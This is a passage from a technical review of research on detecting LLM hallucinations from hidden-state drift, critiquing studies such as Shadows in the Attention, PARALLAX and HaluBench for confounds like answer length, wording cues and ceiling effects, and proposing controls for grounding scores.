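The drift is 5 units for a 25-token answer but 3.6 for a 100-token answer, although each token moves as far in both cases. If wrong answers are longer, they will show less drift for this reason alone. This effect would not reduce spread, so it cannot explain the whole D2HScore result.

Wrong answers are often longer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one dataset, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth. None of the four layer-drift studies includes answer length among its baselines, though *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tests CoE alongside an answer-length baseline.

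Another check is to measure how a score correlates with length among answers with the same correctness label. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score. With Llama, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one dataset but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, so some dependence on length remained.

Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hard questions lead to more errors, and they may also change the hidden states whether or not the model answers correctly. Wang and colleagues found that CoE's lead over other methods was small on easy datasets and large on hard ones. They scored each dataset separately, so differences between datasets cannot have inflated the results. But a single dataset still contains easy and hard questions, and MMLU covers dozens of subjects that a detector might distinguish.

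The best control is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) does this by running identical prompts repeatedly. The hidden states are the same until the model starts to generate, then separate in the upper layers and keep moving apart. Copying a state from a correct run into a hallucinated one corrected the answer in up to 33% of cases, compared with 10% without copying and 13% with a random state. Differences in hidden states can therefore affect correctness even when the question is fixed. The experiment did not test whether hidden states change more from layer to layer in correct runs than in hallucinated ones.

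### Correctness without retrieved evidence

Most of these tests, including GSM8K, TheoremQA and MMLU, give the model questions without evidence, so low drift on them cannot mean that the model ignored a retrieved passage. The results concern correctness, and whether layer drift is also related to grounding is a separate question.

Belebele and SQuAD supply a passage, but the label still depends on the reference answer. According to one Belebele passage, an accordion player gets more volume from the bellows, not from hitting the keys harder. The question asks which tip would *not* be accurate, so the correct choice is hitting the keys harder. Exact match marks this choice correct, but a score that compares it with the passage might penalise it for contradicting the text.

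To test layer drift as a grounding score, researchers could change the passage while keeping the answer fixed, as Xiong and colleagues did with RAGLens. If drift reflects grounding, it should be higher when the passage supports the answer than when the passage contradicts it.

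## Drift away from a starting state: added context, misleading cues and fine-tuning

Drift can also be measured by comparing a layer's hidden state before and after new text is added to the prompt or the model's weights are trained further. Studies of both kinds of change link this drift to hallucination, but their evidence consists mostly of averages over many answers.

### Fifteen rounds of added text

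Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, tested six models on questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. They asked each question once without context and then in 15 rounds, adding one more snippet to the prompt each time. GPT-4o wrote the snippets, and people checked and edited them. The models came from the Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

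Each question had two series of prompts, one with "relevant" snippets and one with "irrelevant" snippets. The relevant snippets were mostly accurate but included a few plausible errors. An answer that repeats one of these errors is faithful to the prompt but incorrect, so a model that used its context more closely could give more wrong answers. The paper describes the irrelevant snippets in one place as misleading text designed to cause hallucinations, and in another as true facts unrelated to the question, which would be quite different tests.

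Wei and colleagues label an answer hallucinated if at least one of three detectors flags it:

1. The answer's BERTScore, a similarity measure based on word vectors, is below 0.7 when compared with the best reference answer.
2. The answer contains a number, name or technical term that the reference answers do not.
3. An entailment model finds that none of the reference answers supports the answer.

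They call this a consensus method and say it reduces both false alarms and misses, but flagging an answer when any one detector flags it reduces misses and increases false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 30% of good answers independently, the three together would flag 66%. Suppose the reference states that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system, and a model correctly adds how many days this takes. The second detector would flag the number, and the third would probably flag the extra detail. The first detector probably contributed little, since the average BERTScores were all above 0.81.

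### Hallucination rates near the ceiling

Wei and colleagues claim that hallucination and drift rise together and level off after five to seven rounds. They argue that the model's attention then "locks" and its hallucinations become hard to correct. Their tables cover seven of the 15 rounds and contradict much of this.

Hallucination rates were already between 78% and 96% in round 1, depending on the model and the type of snippet. The tables don't include a rate for prompts without context, so they don't show how much difference the first snippet made. With irrelevant text, every model reached 100% by round 5. With relevant text, the changes were smaller and less steady. Falcon3-7B went from 82% in round 1 to 98% in round 11, then back to 90% in round 15. Llama3-8B's rate was 90% in both the first and last rounds, although the paper's text reports a rise to about 94%.

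Every rate is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests that the researchers used 50 questions rather than all 817 in TruthfulQA. A rate of exactly 0.9000 would be impossible with 817 questions. If they used 50, some of the differences cited as evidence that larger models are more sensitive to context amount to one or two questions.

The text-quality scores raise a more basic doubt about which text the detectors processed. From round 7 on, models from all three families have identical average BERTScores, 0.8228 with relevant snippets and 0.8119 with irrelevant ones. ROUGE-L falls almost in inverse proportion to the amount of added text, from 0.120 to 0.018 for Falcon3-7B with relevant snippets.

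Both patterns would arise if the program scored the prompt and the answer together. The scored text would grow with every round, lowering its overlap with the short reference. The encoder commonly used for BERTScore reads only the first 512 tokens, which by the later rounds could be the same snippets for every model. The detectors would then mostly be checking the added text, and the hallucination rate would approach 100% whatever the models answered. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also have identical values in the tables on every text measure in rounds 7 and 15, which could be a copying error or another effect of scoring shared text.

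### Four measures of drift from the state without context

Wei and colleagues compare each round with the prompt without context in four ways:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Cosine drift | 1 minus the cosine between the last token's final-layer states with and without the added text |
| Entropy drift | Entropy of the attention weights with the added text, minus the entropy without it |
| JS drift | Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights |
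| Spearman drift | Rank correlation between the two sets of attention weights |

Only cosine drift uses hidden states, and it often fell while the hallucination rate rose:

| Model and added text | Cosine drift, round 1 | Cosine drift, round 9 | Hallucination rate, round 1 | Hallucination rate, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.063 | 90% | 100% |
| Falcon3-7B, relevant | 0.343 | 0.303 | 82% | 92% |
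| Falcon3-7B, irrelevant | 0.361 | 0.325 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B, relevant | 0.193 | 0.222 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant | 0.286 | 0.307 | 94% | 100% |

Drift and hallucination rose together in the last row and in Llama3.2-1B with relevant text. But in the first row, drift more than halved while the hallucination rate reached its maximum, so the two do not always rise together.

Wei and colleagues also argue that relevant text changes a model's internal representation more than irrelevant text does, and that this leads to confident, self-consistent errors. But in Qwen2.5-7B, cosine drift was higher with irrelevant text in every published round, and the study does not measure the models' confidence.

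### The ceiling behind "attention locking"

The locking claim is based on JS drift settling at about 0.69 while Spearman drift approaches zero. JS divergence has an upper limit of ln 2, or about 0.693. JS drift was already between 0.673 and 0.680 in round 1, at least 97% of that limit, so it could hardly rise further.

It starts so high because the two sets of attention weights have different lengths. A longer prompt has more weights, and Wei and colleagues fill the missing positions in the shorter set with values close to zero. Any attention to those positions then counts as a difference. Suppose attention is spread evenly in both prompts, and *r* is the length of the shorter set divided by the length of the longer one. The divergence is:

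JSD = ln 2 − ½[(1 + *r*) ln(1 + *r*) − *r* ln *r*]

As the added text grows, *r* approaches zero and the divergence approaches ln 2. If *r* is 0.006 divided by the round number, the formula, which does not depend on whether an answer is right, reproduces all seven published values for Qwen2.5-7B with relevant text to within 0.0002.

Models do not spread attention evenly and often give much of it to the first token. If both sets of attention weights had half their weight there, the divergence between them could not exceed 0.35. Values near 0.69 therefore suggest that the two sets did not line up token by token, perhaps because the program flattened square attention tables of different widths into single rows.

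Spearman drift also seems to depend mainly on prompt length. In round 3 with relevant text, it was between −0.037 and −0.039 for every model, and the two models in each family had the same value. Models in one family split text into tokens the same way, so their prompts have the same length. Entropy drift increases with length too, because attention spread evenly over *N* tokens has an entropy of ln *N*. Entropy drift never levelled off, and in Qwen2.5-7B with relevant text it rose from 1.71 in round 7 to 2.03 in round 15.

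Wei and colleagues report a correlation of −0.66 between this convergence and how correctable a hallucination is, but they don't describe any experiment in which they tried to correct an answer. The values could settle in the same way in a model that answered every question correctly.

### Trends over rounds and predictions for single answers

Even if drift and hallucination had both risen steadily, drift might not predict which answers were wrong. Both can depend on prompt length without being related to each other among prompts of the same length. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of three rounds, and every answer in a round has the same drift:

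| Round | Drift of right answers | Drift of wrong answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 80% |

The correlation between average drift and the error rate is 1. Within any round, however, drift has an AUROC of 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same drift score. Pooling all 300 answers would raise the AUROC to 0.77, but a detector that only counted the words in the prompt would do equally well.

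A useful test would therefore compare right and wrong answers in the same round. The data from Wei and colleagues include few right answers for this comparison. When the hallucination rate is 100%, there are none. At 90%, a set of 50 questions has only five, and the AUROC of a useless detector could easily be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 by chance.

The same problem affects their claim that models trade off absorbing context against keeping attention focused. They report a correlation of −0.71 across six models, with *p* below 0.01, but six independent points with that correlation would give a *p* of about 0.11. They may have counted several rounds from each model as separate evidence, although those rounds are not independent.

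Changing the reference point would remove much of the length problem. LUMINA, for example, compares real documents with random ones, so both prompts contain documents. In the TruthfulQA experiment, adding a third series with accurate, helpful snippets of the same length would show whether drift accompanies errors or just longer prompts.

### Alignment with the prompt's context, averaged by model

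Distributional Semantics Tracing, the method behind the earlier example of the river and the bank, judges drift against the meaning that fits the prompt. It has three main steps:

1. Apply the logit lens to the hidden state at the answer position in each layer, and keep a small set of the highest-ranked concepts.
2. Estimate how strongly these concepts support one another by changing internal states and measuring the effect.
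3. Compare the chain of concepts that fits the context with any competing chain.

The alignment score is the strength of the chain that fits the context. In one example, the prompt is "I am in a forest. I see a trunk", followed by a question about whether the trunk is a car part. The model answers "Yes". The word "forest" supports the tree meaning, but the usual association between "trunk" and "car" has more influence on the answer. The alignment score, which here is the strength of the tree chain, falls across the layers as the car chain becomes stronger.

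Calculating the score means deciding which chain fits the context. This is easy in a test built around ambiguous words, but for an ordinary question it may require knowing the right answer.

The correlation of −0.863 mentioned earlier is between models' average alignment scores and their hallucination rates, so each data point is a model rather than an answer. The study's result tables cover six models, from 135 million to 9 billion parameters. If the correlation was calculated from these six models, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.98 to −0.17.

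This supports the claim that models with better-aligned states tend to hallucinate less, but it does not establish that low alignment identifies any one model's wrong answers. The three rounds in the table above could equally be three models with different error rates. A more capable model might have clearer internal representations and also make fewer errors, without alignment separating its right answers from its wrong ones. According to the study's discussion of limitations, models with poorer representations should hallucinate more and give a weaker tracing signal, which could produce this correlation.

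The layer-by-layer traces cover single examples, such as the river and the bank, where the study describes the error as inevitable by layer 28. Testing whether such traces predict errors would require scoring many right and wrong answers from the same model and calculating an AUROC.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than the prompt. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it forget old ones. They asked questions without providing retrieved evidence and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model knew the fact before fine-tuning.

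The researchers tested which facts Qwen2.5-1.5B could already recall by asking it each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if every answer was correct and unknown if none was. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts left out of training.

Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the decline came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

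Self-distillation largely prevented the decline. After one pass through the known facts, Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model. They continued training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's next-word probabilities:

loss = error on the training answers + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Held-out accuracy ended at 91%, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and responses, accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 8 points under ordinary fine-tuning and by 2 points with self-distillation.

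### Drift in the representations of known places

Kaplan and colleagues measured drift in a separate experiment, in which they taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Drift is the average change in the hidden states of known places that were not in the training data:

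drift = average of [1 − cos(state before fine-tuning, state now)]

They took each state from the last token of the place name in layer 14, the middle of the model.

| Invented places and training method | Final drift | Fall in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like, ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | About 10 points |
| Name-like, self-distillation | 5% | About 3 points |
| Random identifiers, ordinary fine-tuning | 5% | About 2 points |

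A drift of 11% means an average cosine of 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27° if every state moved equally. It does not mean that 11% of the facts changed. The 15-point fall in accuracy comes from the earlier experiment with real facts, so it should not be paired with these drift figures.

Drift rose to about 5% in all three conditions during the first pass through the data, as the model learned the question format. Kaplan and colleagues do not associate this early drift with forgetting, so some drift can be harmless. The large loss of accuracy occurred only with the further rise to 11%.

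### Whether drift causes the forgetting

The experiment is good evidence that new names cause more forgetting when they resemble old ones. Kaplan and colleagues changed the names while keeping the number of facts, the question format and the training procedure the same. They also took the invented places with name-like names and replaced one or two tokens in each with pieces of random identifiers. As the average cosine similarity between invented and real places rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, forgetting rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

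The evidence that drift causes forgetting is weaker, because the researchers changed the data and the loss but only observed the drift. Self-distillation acts directly on the output probabilities, so it could protect the right answers and reduce drift as a side effect. Two further tests suggest that the outputs matter. Limiting the penalty to the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as using the whole vocabulary. Forgetting stayed at about 10 points when the penalty used 76 random tokens, or when it applied to movement of the weights instead.

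The mathematical explanation that Kaplan and colleagues propose does not need drift at all. It treats the model as a memory in which each place *x* has a key vector *k*(*x*) and each country *y* has an output vector *u*(*y*). Suppose the model takes one training step on a new place *j* in country *a*. For an old place *h*, the score of country *y* changes by:

change = η × [*u*(*y*) · (*u*(*a*) − *ū*)] × [*k*(*j*) · *k*(*h*)]

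Here η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. If Milan's key is (1, 0) and Bergadena's is (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 0.8. A random identifier with the key (0.1, 0.995) has a dot product of 0.1 with Milan's key. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then shifts the model's prediction for Milan toward Greece eight times as strongly as learning the same about the identifier.

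The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but Kaplan and colleagues identify the keys with the hidden states whose drift they measured. In the derivation, the model can forget that Milan is in Italy even if Milan's hidden state does not change. Drift might make the forgetting worse, or it might be another result of the same weight changes.

Under this account, forgetting should also increase with the sum of the squared overlaps between new and old keys. The raw cosines do not fit this prediction. An average cosine of 0.45 gives a sum of at least 202,500 for a million random identifiers, while the sum for 10,000 name-like places can't exceed 10,000. But the identifiers caused only about 4 points of forgetting, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. A direction shared by all hidden states may inflate the cosines for the identifiers, as it can with the Semantic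 Alignment Score. Centring the states before computing the cosines might restore the predicted order.

The published comparison uses averages for each training condition, so it does not show whether hidden states drifted more for the facts the model forgot than for those it kept. Comparing these two groups would test whether drift predicts individual errors. To test whether drift causes errors, researchers could copy Milan's original layer-14 state into the fine-tuned model and check whether it answers "Italy" again.

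## Do the scores measure grounding or the wording of the answer?

A detector can separate faithful answers from hallucinated ones without using the evidence. If the wrong answers in a dataset are longer or more formal than the right ones, a probe can learn that difference from the hidden states and score well, but it will miss a false answer that reads like a true one. Surface cues such as length gave the largest gain in Li and colleagues' detector for knowledge-graph answers. The most direct check is to remove the evidence and measure how much of the detector's performance remains.

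### The answer-only audit

Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, applied this check to probes that use the way hidden states and logit-lens predictions develop inside a model. They fed the model already written answers under three conditions:

1. The answer alone
2. The question and the answer
3. The question, the retrieved evidence and the answer

Grounding is a relation between an answer and its evidence, so a probe that measured only grounding would do no better than guessing under the first two conditions.

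The main test used PHANTOM, a set of questions about company filings with the US financial regulator. As *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) explains, its designers built each question and answer from a passage of roughly 500 tokens. With the question, evidence and answer all present, a hidden-state probe reached an average precision of 0.97. The answer alone supplied 80.6% of the signal above the baseline:

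share = (average precision with the answer alone − baseline) / (average precision with everything − baseline)

The natural baseline is the score from guessing. If half the answers were hallucinated, that baseline would be 0.5, and the full probe would be 0.47 above it. The answer-only probe would be 0.806 × 0.47 = 0.38 above it, at 0.88. If only a fifth were hallucinated, the same share would put the answer-only probe at 0.82. The question and the evidence together supply the remaining 19.4% of the full probe's gain over the baseline, so if the question helps, the evidence contributes less than that.

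Two controls test whether a fault in the experiment produced this result. The first randomly shuffles the training labels but leaves the hidden states and the test labels unchanged. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a probe study on another subject, uses the same control. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the training labels and the hidden states, so if the probe still beats guessing, the data split or the fitting procedure is at fault.

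The second control replaces the answer with a hash, normally a string of meaningless characters computed from the original text. This removes the wording but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. If the probe still worked, it would have to be using something other than the wording, such as a trace of which file the answer came from. Magata and Shimomura conclude from the two controls that the signal comes from the natural sequence of words in the answer, not from a simple leak.

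The result varied with who or what wrote the wrong answers. In a stress test, Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the question, the evidence and the correct answer, then wrote wrong answers of specified types. The answer-only probe did nearly as well as the full one on this test. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the true and the false answers, the answer-only probe was much weaker, and adding the question gave a modest but consistent gain. This is consistent with the probe partly recognising deliberately wrong text written by a language model, though the datasets also differ in subject and length.

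PHANTOM may be especially easy to learn in this way because most of its errors are of one kind. *Beyond Binary Detection* reports that 81.3% of them are misrepresentations of the source, and that a public review noted how few were of other kinds, such as swapped names. A probe could learn the wording typical of misrepresentations.

### Limits of the answer-only share

An answer-only probe can use more than wording, because the language model's hidden states may reflect whether the answer agrees with what the model learned in training. SAPLMA, the single-layer probe, was designed to detect this agreement. If the model learned a company's revenue in training, the probe could detect a false figure without the model seeing the filing. A probe that relies on this knowledge does not measure whether the answer is grounded in the filing.

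A classifier that never uses the model would separate the two explanations. As a control, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* replaces the hidden states with weighted counts of three- to five-character sequences in the text. If such a classifier did as well as the answer-only probe on PHANTOM, wording would be enough to explain the result. If it did much worse, that would suggest that the model's knowledge contributes.

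The share also depends on the audit crediting the answer first, including for any signal that the evidence could also provide. If every hallucinated answer in a dataset were wordy and contradicted its passage, one probe could detect them all from the wordiness and another from the contradiction. The audit would attribute 100% of the signal to the answer even if the full probe relied entirely on the evidence. The 80.6% therefore shows how much of the signal on PHANTOM can be recovered without the evidence, but not how the full probe detects hallucinations. Testing that requires changing the evidence while keeping the answer the same.

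CORTEX might do better in this audit than a probe on a single run, because subtracting the run without documents should cancel any effect of wording that is the same in both runs. Some wording effects could survive, because common words and rare names may shift by different amounts when the model receives any document. Furumai and colleagues did not test CORTEX with the evidence removed from both runs, but that test would be uninformative because the subtraction would always give zero. A better control would replace the real document with an unrelated one.

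### PARALLAX and its text-only baseline

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that the same problem affects much of the research on hallucination detection. Their study covers 22 methods, 12 open models and six datasets, but they ran all 22 methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They ran four methods on the other eleven models, using two datasets.

Their main objection is to datasets they call teacher-forced, in which the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. They put four of the six in this group: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. The term normally means only that a model processes an already written answer, which need not reveal whether the answer is correct. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), for example, runs each model's own answer back through it and records the hidden states just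 before the answer begins and at its last token. The first of these states cannot reflect the answer's wording, because the model has not yet processed any of it.

To measure how much the text gives away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a baseline called TxtEmb:

score = cosine(word weights of the hallucinated answer, word weights of the reference answer)

The weights come from TF-IDF, which counts each word in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The study flags a method's result as a possible artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's.

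TxtEmb is a weaker control than the answer-only probe because it uses the reference answer. Taken literally, the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so the program must apply it to each answer separately to rank them. A correct answer identical to the reference then has a cosine of 1. In the earlier example from HaluEval, "U.S. Highway 70" would have a lower cosine than the reference, "U.S. Highway 60", although the two have the same style and length. A detector without the reference answer could not make this comparison, so a high TxtEmb score does not establish that wording alone reveals the label.

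On the legal questions, for example, TxtEmb reached 0.89, but most of the 22 methods were close to 0.5. If the prompt contained both answers, a probe might find the label there. A diagram in the study marks the two answers as "Correct" and "Hallucination". Yet SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, which is hard to explain if the label was written in the prompt. HaluEval supplies both answers to each question, but a researcher can choose to give a model one at a time.

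### The fall from 0.96 to 0.62

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built their own probe, DRIFT. It averages hidden states over the response tokens at each of four layers, located at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth. For each of the six pairs of layers, it records the difference between the two averages, their cosine and the distance between them. They train a logistic classifier on these features to predict hallucination. Like D2HScore, DRIFT measures change relative to an earlier layer, but its classifier receives the direction of the change as well as its size.

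DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but 0.62 on answers the model generated itself. This is the most useful comparison in the study because both tests used the same questions, with answers from different sources.

The fall of 0.34 still reflects several changes at once. According to the *HaluEval* paper, ChatGPT wrote the errors and also helped select the most plausible and difficult ones. A model's own errors may differ in subject and frequency, and their wording may be less obvious. They also need new labels, and labelling mistakes lower the measured AUROC. The comparison supports the view that prepared answers make detection look easier, but it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to wording.

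The starting figure is also uncertain. The main results give DRIFT a score of 0.96 on HaluEval, a table of checks gives 0.91, and the diagonal of a table on transfer between datasets gives 0.64. All three scores appear to be for DRIFT trained and tested on the prepared HaluEval answers with Llama-3.3-70B. If 0.64 were correct, there would be almost no fall in the score.

### Layer differences add nothing to the raw states

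An ablation of DRIFT bears directly on whether drift predicts hallucination. Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave the same kind of classifier the averaged hidden states themselves, joined end to end, without any differences between layers. These are the average AUROCs over the 12 models:

| Input to the classifier | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between layers (DRIFT) | 0.669 | 0.879 |
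| Raw states from the layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| Last token at one layer (SAPLMA) | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, the raw states did better than the differences on all 12 models. On HaluBench, they did better on eight and tied on one. One description of the ablation mentions only three of the four layers. If that description is accurate, the raw states achieved these results with less input.

The result is less surprising given that a logistic classifier can compute differences between layers from the raw states. It adds up its inputs with learned weights, so if it gives an entry in a later layer a weight of 2 and the same entry in an earlier layer a weight of −2, it computes twice their difference. The raw states therefore contain every difference that DRIFT uses, as well as the position the layers have in common, which subtraction removes. DRIFT adds only the cosines and distances, which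 evidently helped little. In these data, the position of a hidden state seems to matter at least as much as its change across layers.

*PARALLAX* also reports that HalluShift is close to guessing, but it tested only a single cosine distance between two layers. The original HalluShift combines many such measures with word probabilities in a trained classifier. The simplified score had an AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench, and reversing it would give 0.69. If a larger distance was treated as more suspicious, hidden states usually changed direction less between the two layers when the answer was hallucinated. This agrees with D2HScore, in which wrong answers show less drift between layers, although that method measures distance rather than angle. The pattern did not appear on RAGTruth, where the simplified score had an AUROC of 0.52.

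### HaluBench answers were mostly not freely generated

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their positive conclusions largely on HaluBench, where DRIFT reached 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911 on Llama-3.3-70B. They say its answers were freely generated and labeled by an automatic judge, so they treat it as unaffected by the problem they found in HaluEval.

The paper that introduced HaluBench describes something different. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled it from six sources:

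| Source | Examples | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | About 10,000 | Reference answers and errors written by ChatGPT |
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 1,000 each | Half reference answers, half altered by GPT-4o |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Ordinary model output |

Only the 900 RAGTruth answers in HaluBench, about 6% of the total, were ordinary model output. About two-thirds of the benchmark comes from HaluEval, the dataset whose results *PARALLAX* discounts. In the other four sources, an answer was labeled hallucinated if it had been altered. People who checked 200 of these examples agreed with the labels 94% of the time, so label quality is not the main concern.

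Wording could help a detector here too. In one example, the question is which city two New York skyscrapers are in. The hallucinated answer is a full sentence that repeats both buildings' names and places them in Albany, though a city name would have been enough. The GPT-4o alterations probably leave fewer clues in the wording, because GPT-4o was told to change the correct answer subtly.

The *PARALLAX* results also suggest that HaluBench contains text cues. TxtEmb scored 0.77 on it, although a diagram in the paper shows the baseline at about 0.50 for both "live" datasets. A probe that compares hidden states before and after the answer reached 0.97, and *PARALLAX* dismisses the same probe's near-perfect scores on HaluEval and MedHallu as artefacts. DRIFT's 0.915 therefore cannot show that the method detects naturally occurring hallucinations. A random sample of 500 HaluBench examples would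 contain only about 30 ordinary model answers.

RAGTruth contains ordinary output, but its labels apply to answers that six older models wrote. Llama-3.3-70B was not one of them, so for the labels to apply, it must have processed answers that other models had already written. *OpenHalDet* comes closer to live testing because each tested model writes its own responses to RAGTruth prompts. GPT-4o-mini then labels each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention.

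### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

The results table in *PARALLAX* contradicts the paper's most pessimistic claim, that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and so none was reliably better than guessing. In the table, a probe on how much activations vary between ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and PRISM, which adds a prompt about truthfulness, scored 0.39. The discussion and the row for the best result both omit the 0.78. Every RAGTruth result comes from a single reading model, Llama-3.3-70B.

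Other studies obtained much higher scores with one of the same methods, SAPLMA:

| Study | RAGTruth answers | SAPLMA AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *PARALLAX* | 500, from news and question answering | 0.46 |
| Yeh and colleagues | All three tasks | 0.65–0.83 |
| Xiong and colleagues, and *TPA* | All three tasks | 0.70–0.80 |
| Furumai and colleagues | 5,934, from question answering only | 0.81–0.89 |

The third row probably contains fewer independent measurements than it seems to. Xiong and colleagues give 0.8029 for Llama-2 13B, and so does *TPA* (2025), which introduces another RAG detector. *TPA* also gives 0.7092 for Llama-3 8B, the same figure as in ReDeEP. Separate experiments would rarely agree to four decimal places, so these studies probably reused published baselines. ReDeEP lists the same entropy results for Llama-2 7B as for 13B, which looked like a copying error, and *TPA* repeats them.

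Chance in the test set cannot turn a true AUROC of 0.80 into 0.46, whether *PARALLAX* tested on 100 RAGTruth answers or all 500. The paper holds out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 100 RAGTruth answers, about 31 with one label and 69 with the other. With that few answers, a useless detector could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. However, the paper's confidence intervals for other datasets are too narrow for a fifth of the data and fit the full samples, so the researchers may have pooled predictions from several splits. With all 500 answers, the range for guessing would be about 0.44 to 0.56.

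The smaller training set is a more likely explanation. Furumai and colleagues trained on 4,530 answers. *PARALLAX* used only about 400, although each hidden state in its main model contains more than 8,000 numbers. But about 400 examples were enough to reach 0.91 on HaluBench, where performance had already levelled off at 20. RAGTruth errors may be harder to learn from so few examples.

Recognising RAGTruth's business descriptions, most of which contain hallucinations, helps a detector score well on the full collection. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.809 for Llama-2 13B and 0.708 for Llama-3 8B with a naive classifier, close to what a detector would get from knowing only which task each answer came from. SAPLMA's published figures on the same two models are 0.803 and 0.709, so its success on the full collection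 may not depend on the retrieved evidence at all.

This cannot explain the result of Furumai and colleagues, who used only question answering, though recognising which of the six models wrote an answer could still have helped them. The *PARALLAX* sample apparently leaves out business descriptions. That would remove the easiest cue and lower a score of 0.80, but probably not to 0.46.

*PARALLAX* ran its models with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight at one of 16 levels. The rounding changes the hidden states slightly, but it is unlikely to have erased the signal, because SAPLMA scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA and 0.91 on HaluBench with the same compressed model.

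Furumai and colleagues state that every method received the question, the retrieved documents and the answer. *PARALLAX* states that it processed the prompt and the response, and that the prompt gives the hidden states the context of the question, but it does not say whether the retrieved passages were included. Without them, a probe could not check an answer against its source. But the answer-only audit suggests that some signal often remains even without the evidence, so missing passages alone may not explain a score this low.

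None of these differences clearly explains the conflict. A mismatch between answers and labels would push a probe's score toward 0.5, but it would not easily produce the 0.78 in the same column. The variance probe may have picked up something about the prompts, such as their task or difficulty, from its ten new samples, while the link to the individual answers was lost. It is just as possible that the 0.78 is an error.

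The stronger evidence suggests that hidden states can help distinguish hallucinated answers from good ones in RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues obtained 0.82 to 0.88 within each task using only answers by Llama-2 7B, so differences between tasks or between models could not explain the result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu showed that one set-up fails on RAGTruth, which doesn't rule out a usable signal in hidden states. But that signal may not reflect grounding, since one model's hallucinated answers on a single task can also differ from its good ones in length and wording.

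### Controls for a grounding score

Five controls would help to separate grounding from these alternatives. The last column gives the closest published test.

| Control | Procedure | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Train and test the same detector without the question or evidence | Magata and Shimomura: most of the signal remained on PHANTOM |
| Swapped evidence | Keep the answer but change the passage so that the label reverses | Xiong and colleagues: one feature responded as expected in three selected cases |
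| Word overlap | Compare the detector with the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage | Singh and colleagues: overlap was one of the inputs, with no separate result |
| Answer length | Compare the detector with length alone, or test it on answers of similar length | *The Illusion of Progress*: two hidden-state scores closely followed length |
| New dataset | Fix the detector, then test it on data from another source | Several trained probes: accuracy usually fell, sometimes to chance |

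No score has published results for all five. The Semantic Alignment Score has perhaps the largest gap, because its detector has no version that uses only the surface cues. In a related check, the angle to the question alone worked better than the full Semantic Grounding Index.

Yeh and colleagues tested ReDeEP on new data, HalluRAG, where a general measure of uncertainty did better. The random documents used in their own detector, LUMINA, resemble the swapped-evidence control, but they usually contain nothing about the question. A passage on the same subject that contradicts the answer is a harder test.

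CORTEX was trained separately for each of its two datasets, so its results show that the method can be trained in both settings, but not that a detector trained for one works on the other. DRIFT transferred poorly when tested. It scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, which has mostly the same material, but 0.31 after training on RAGTruth.

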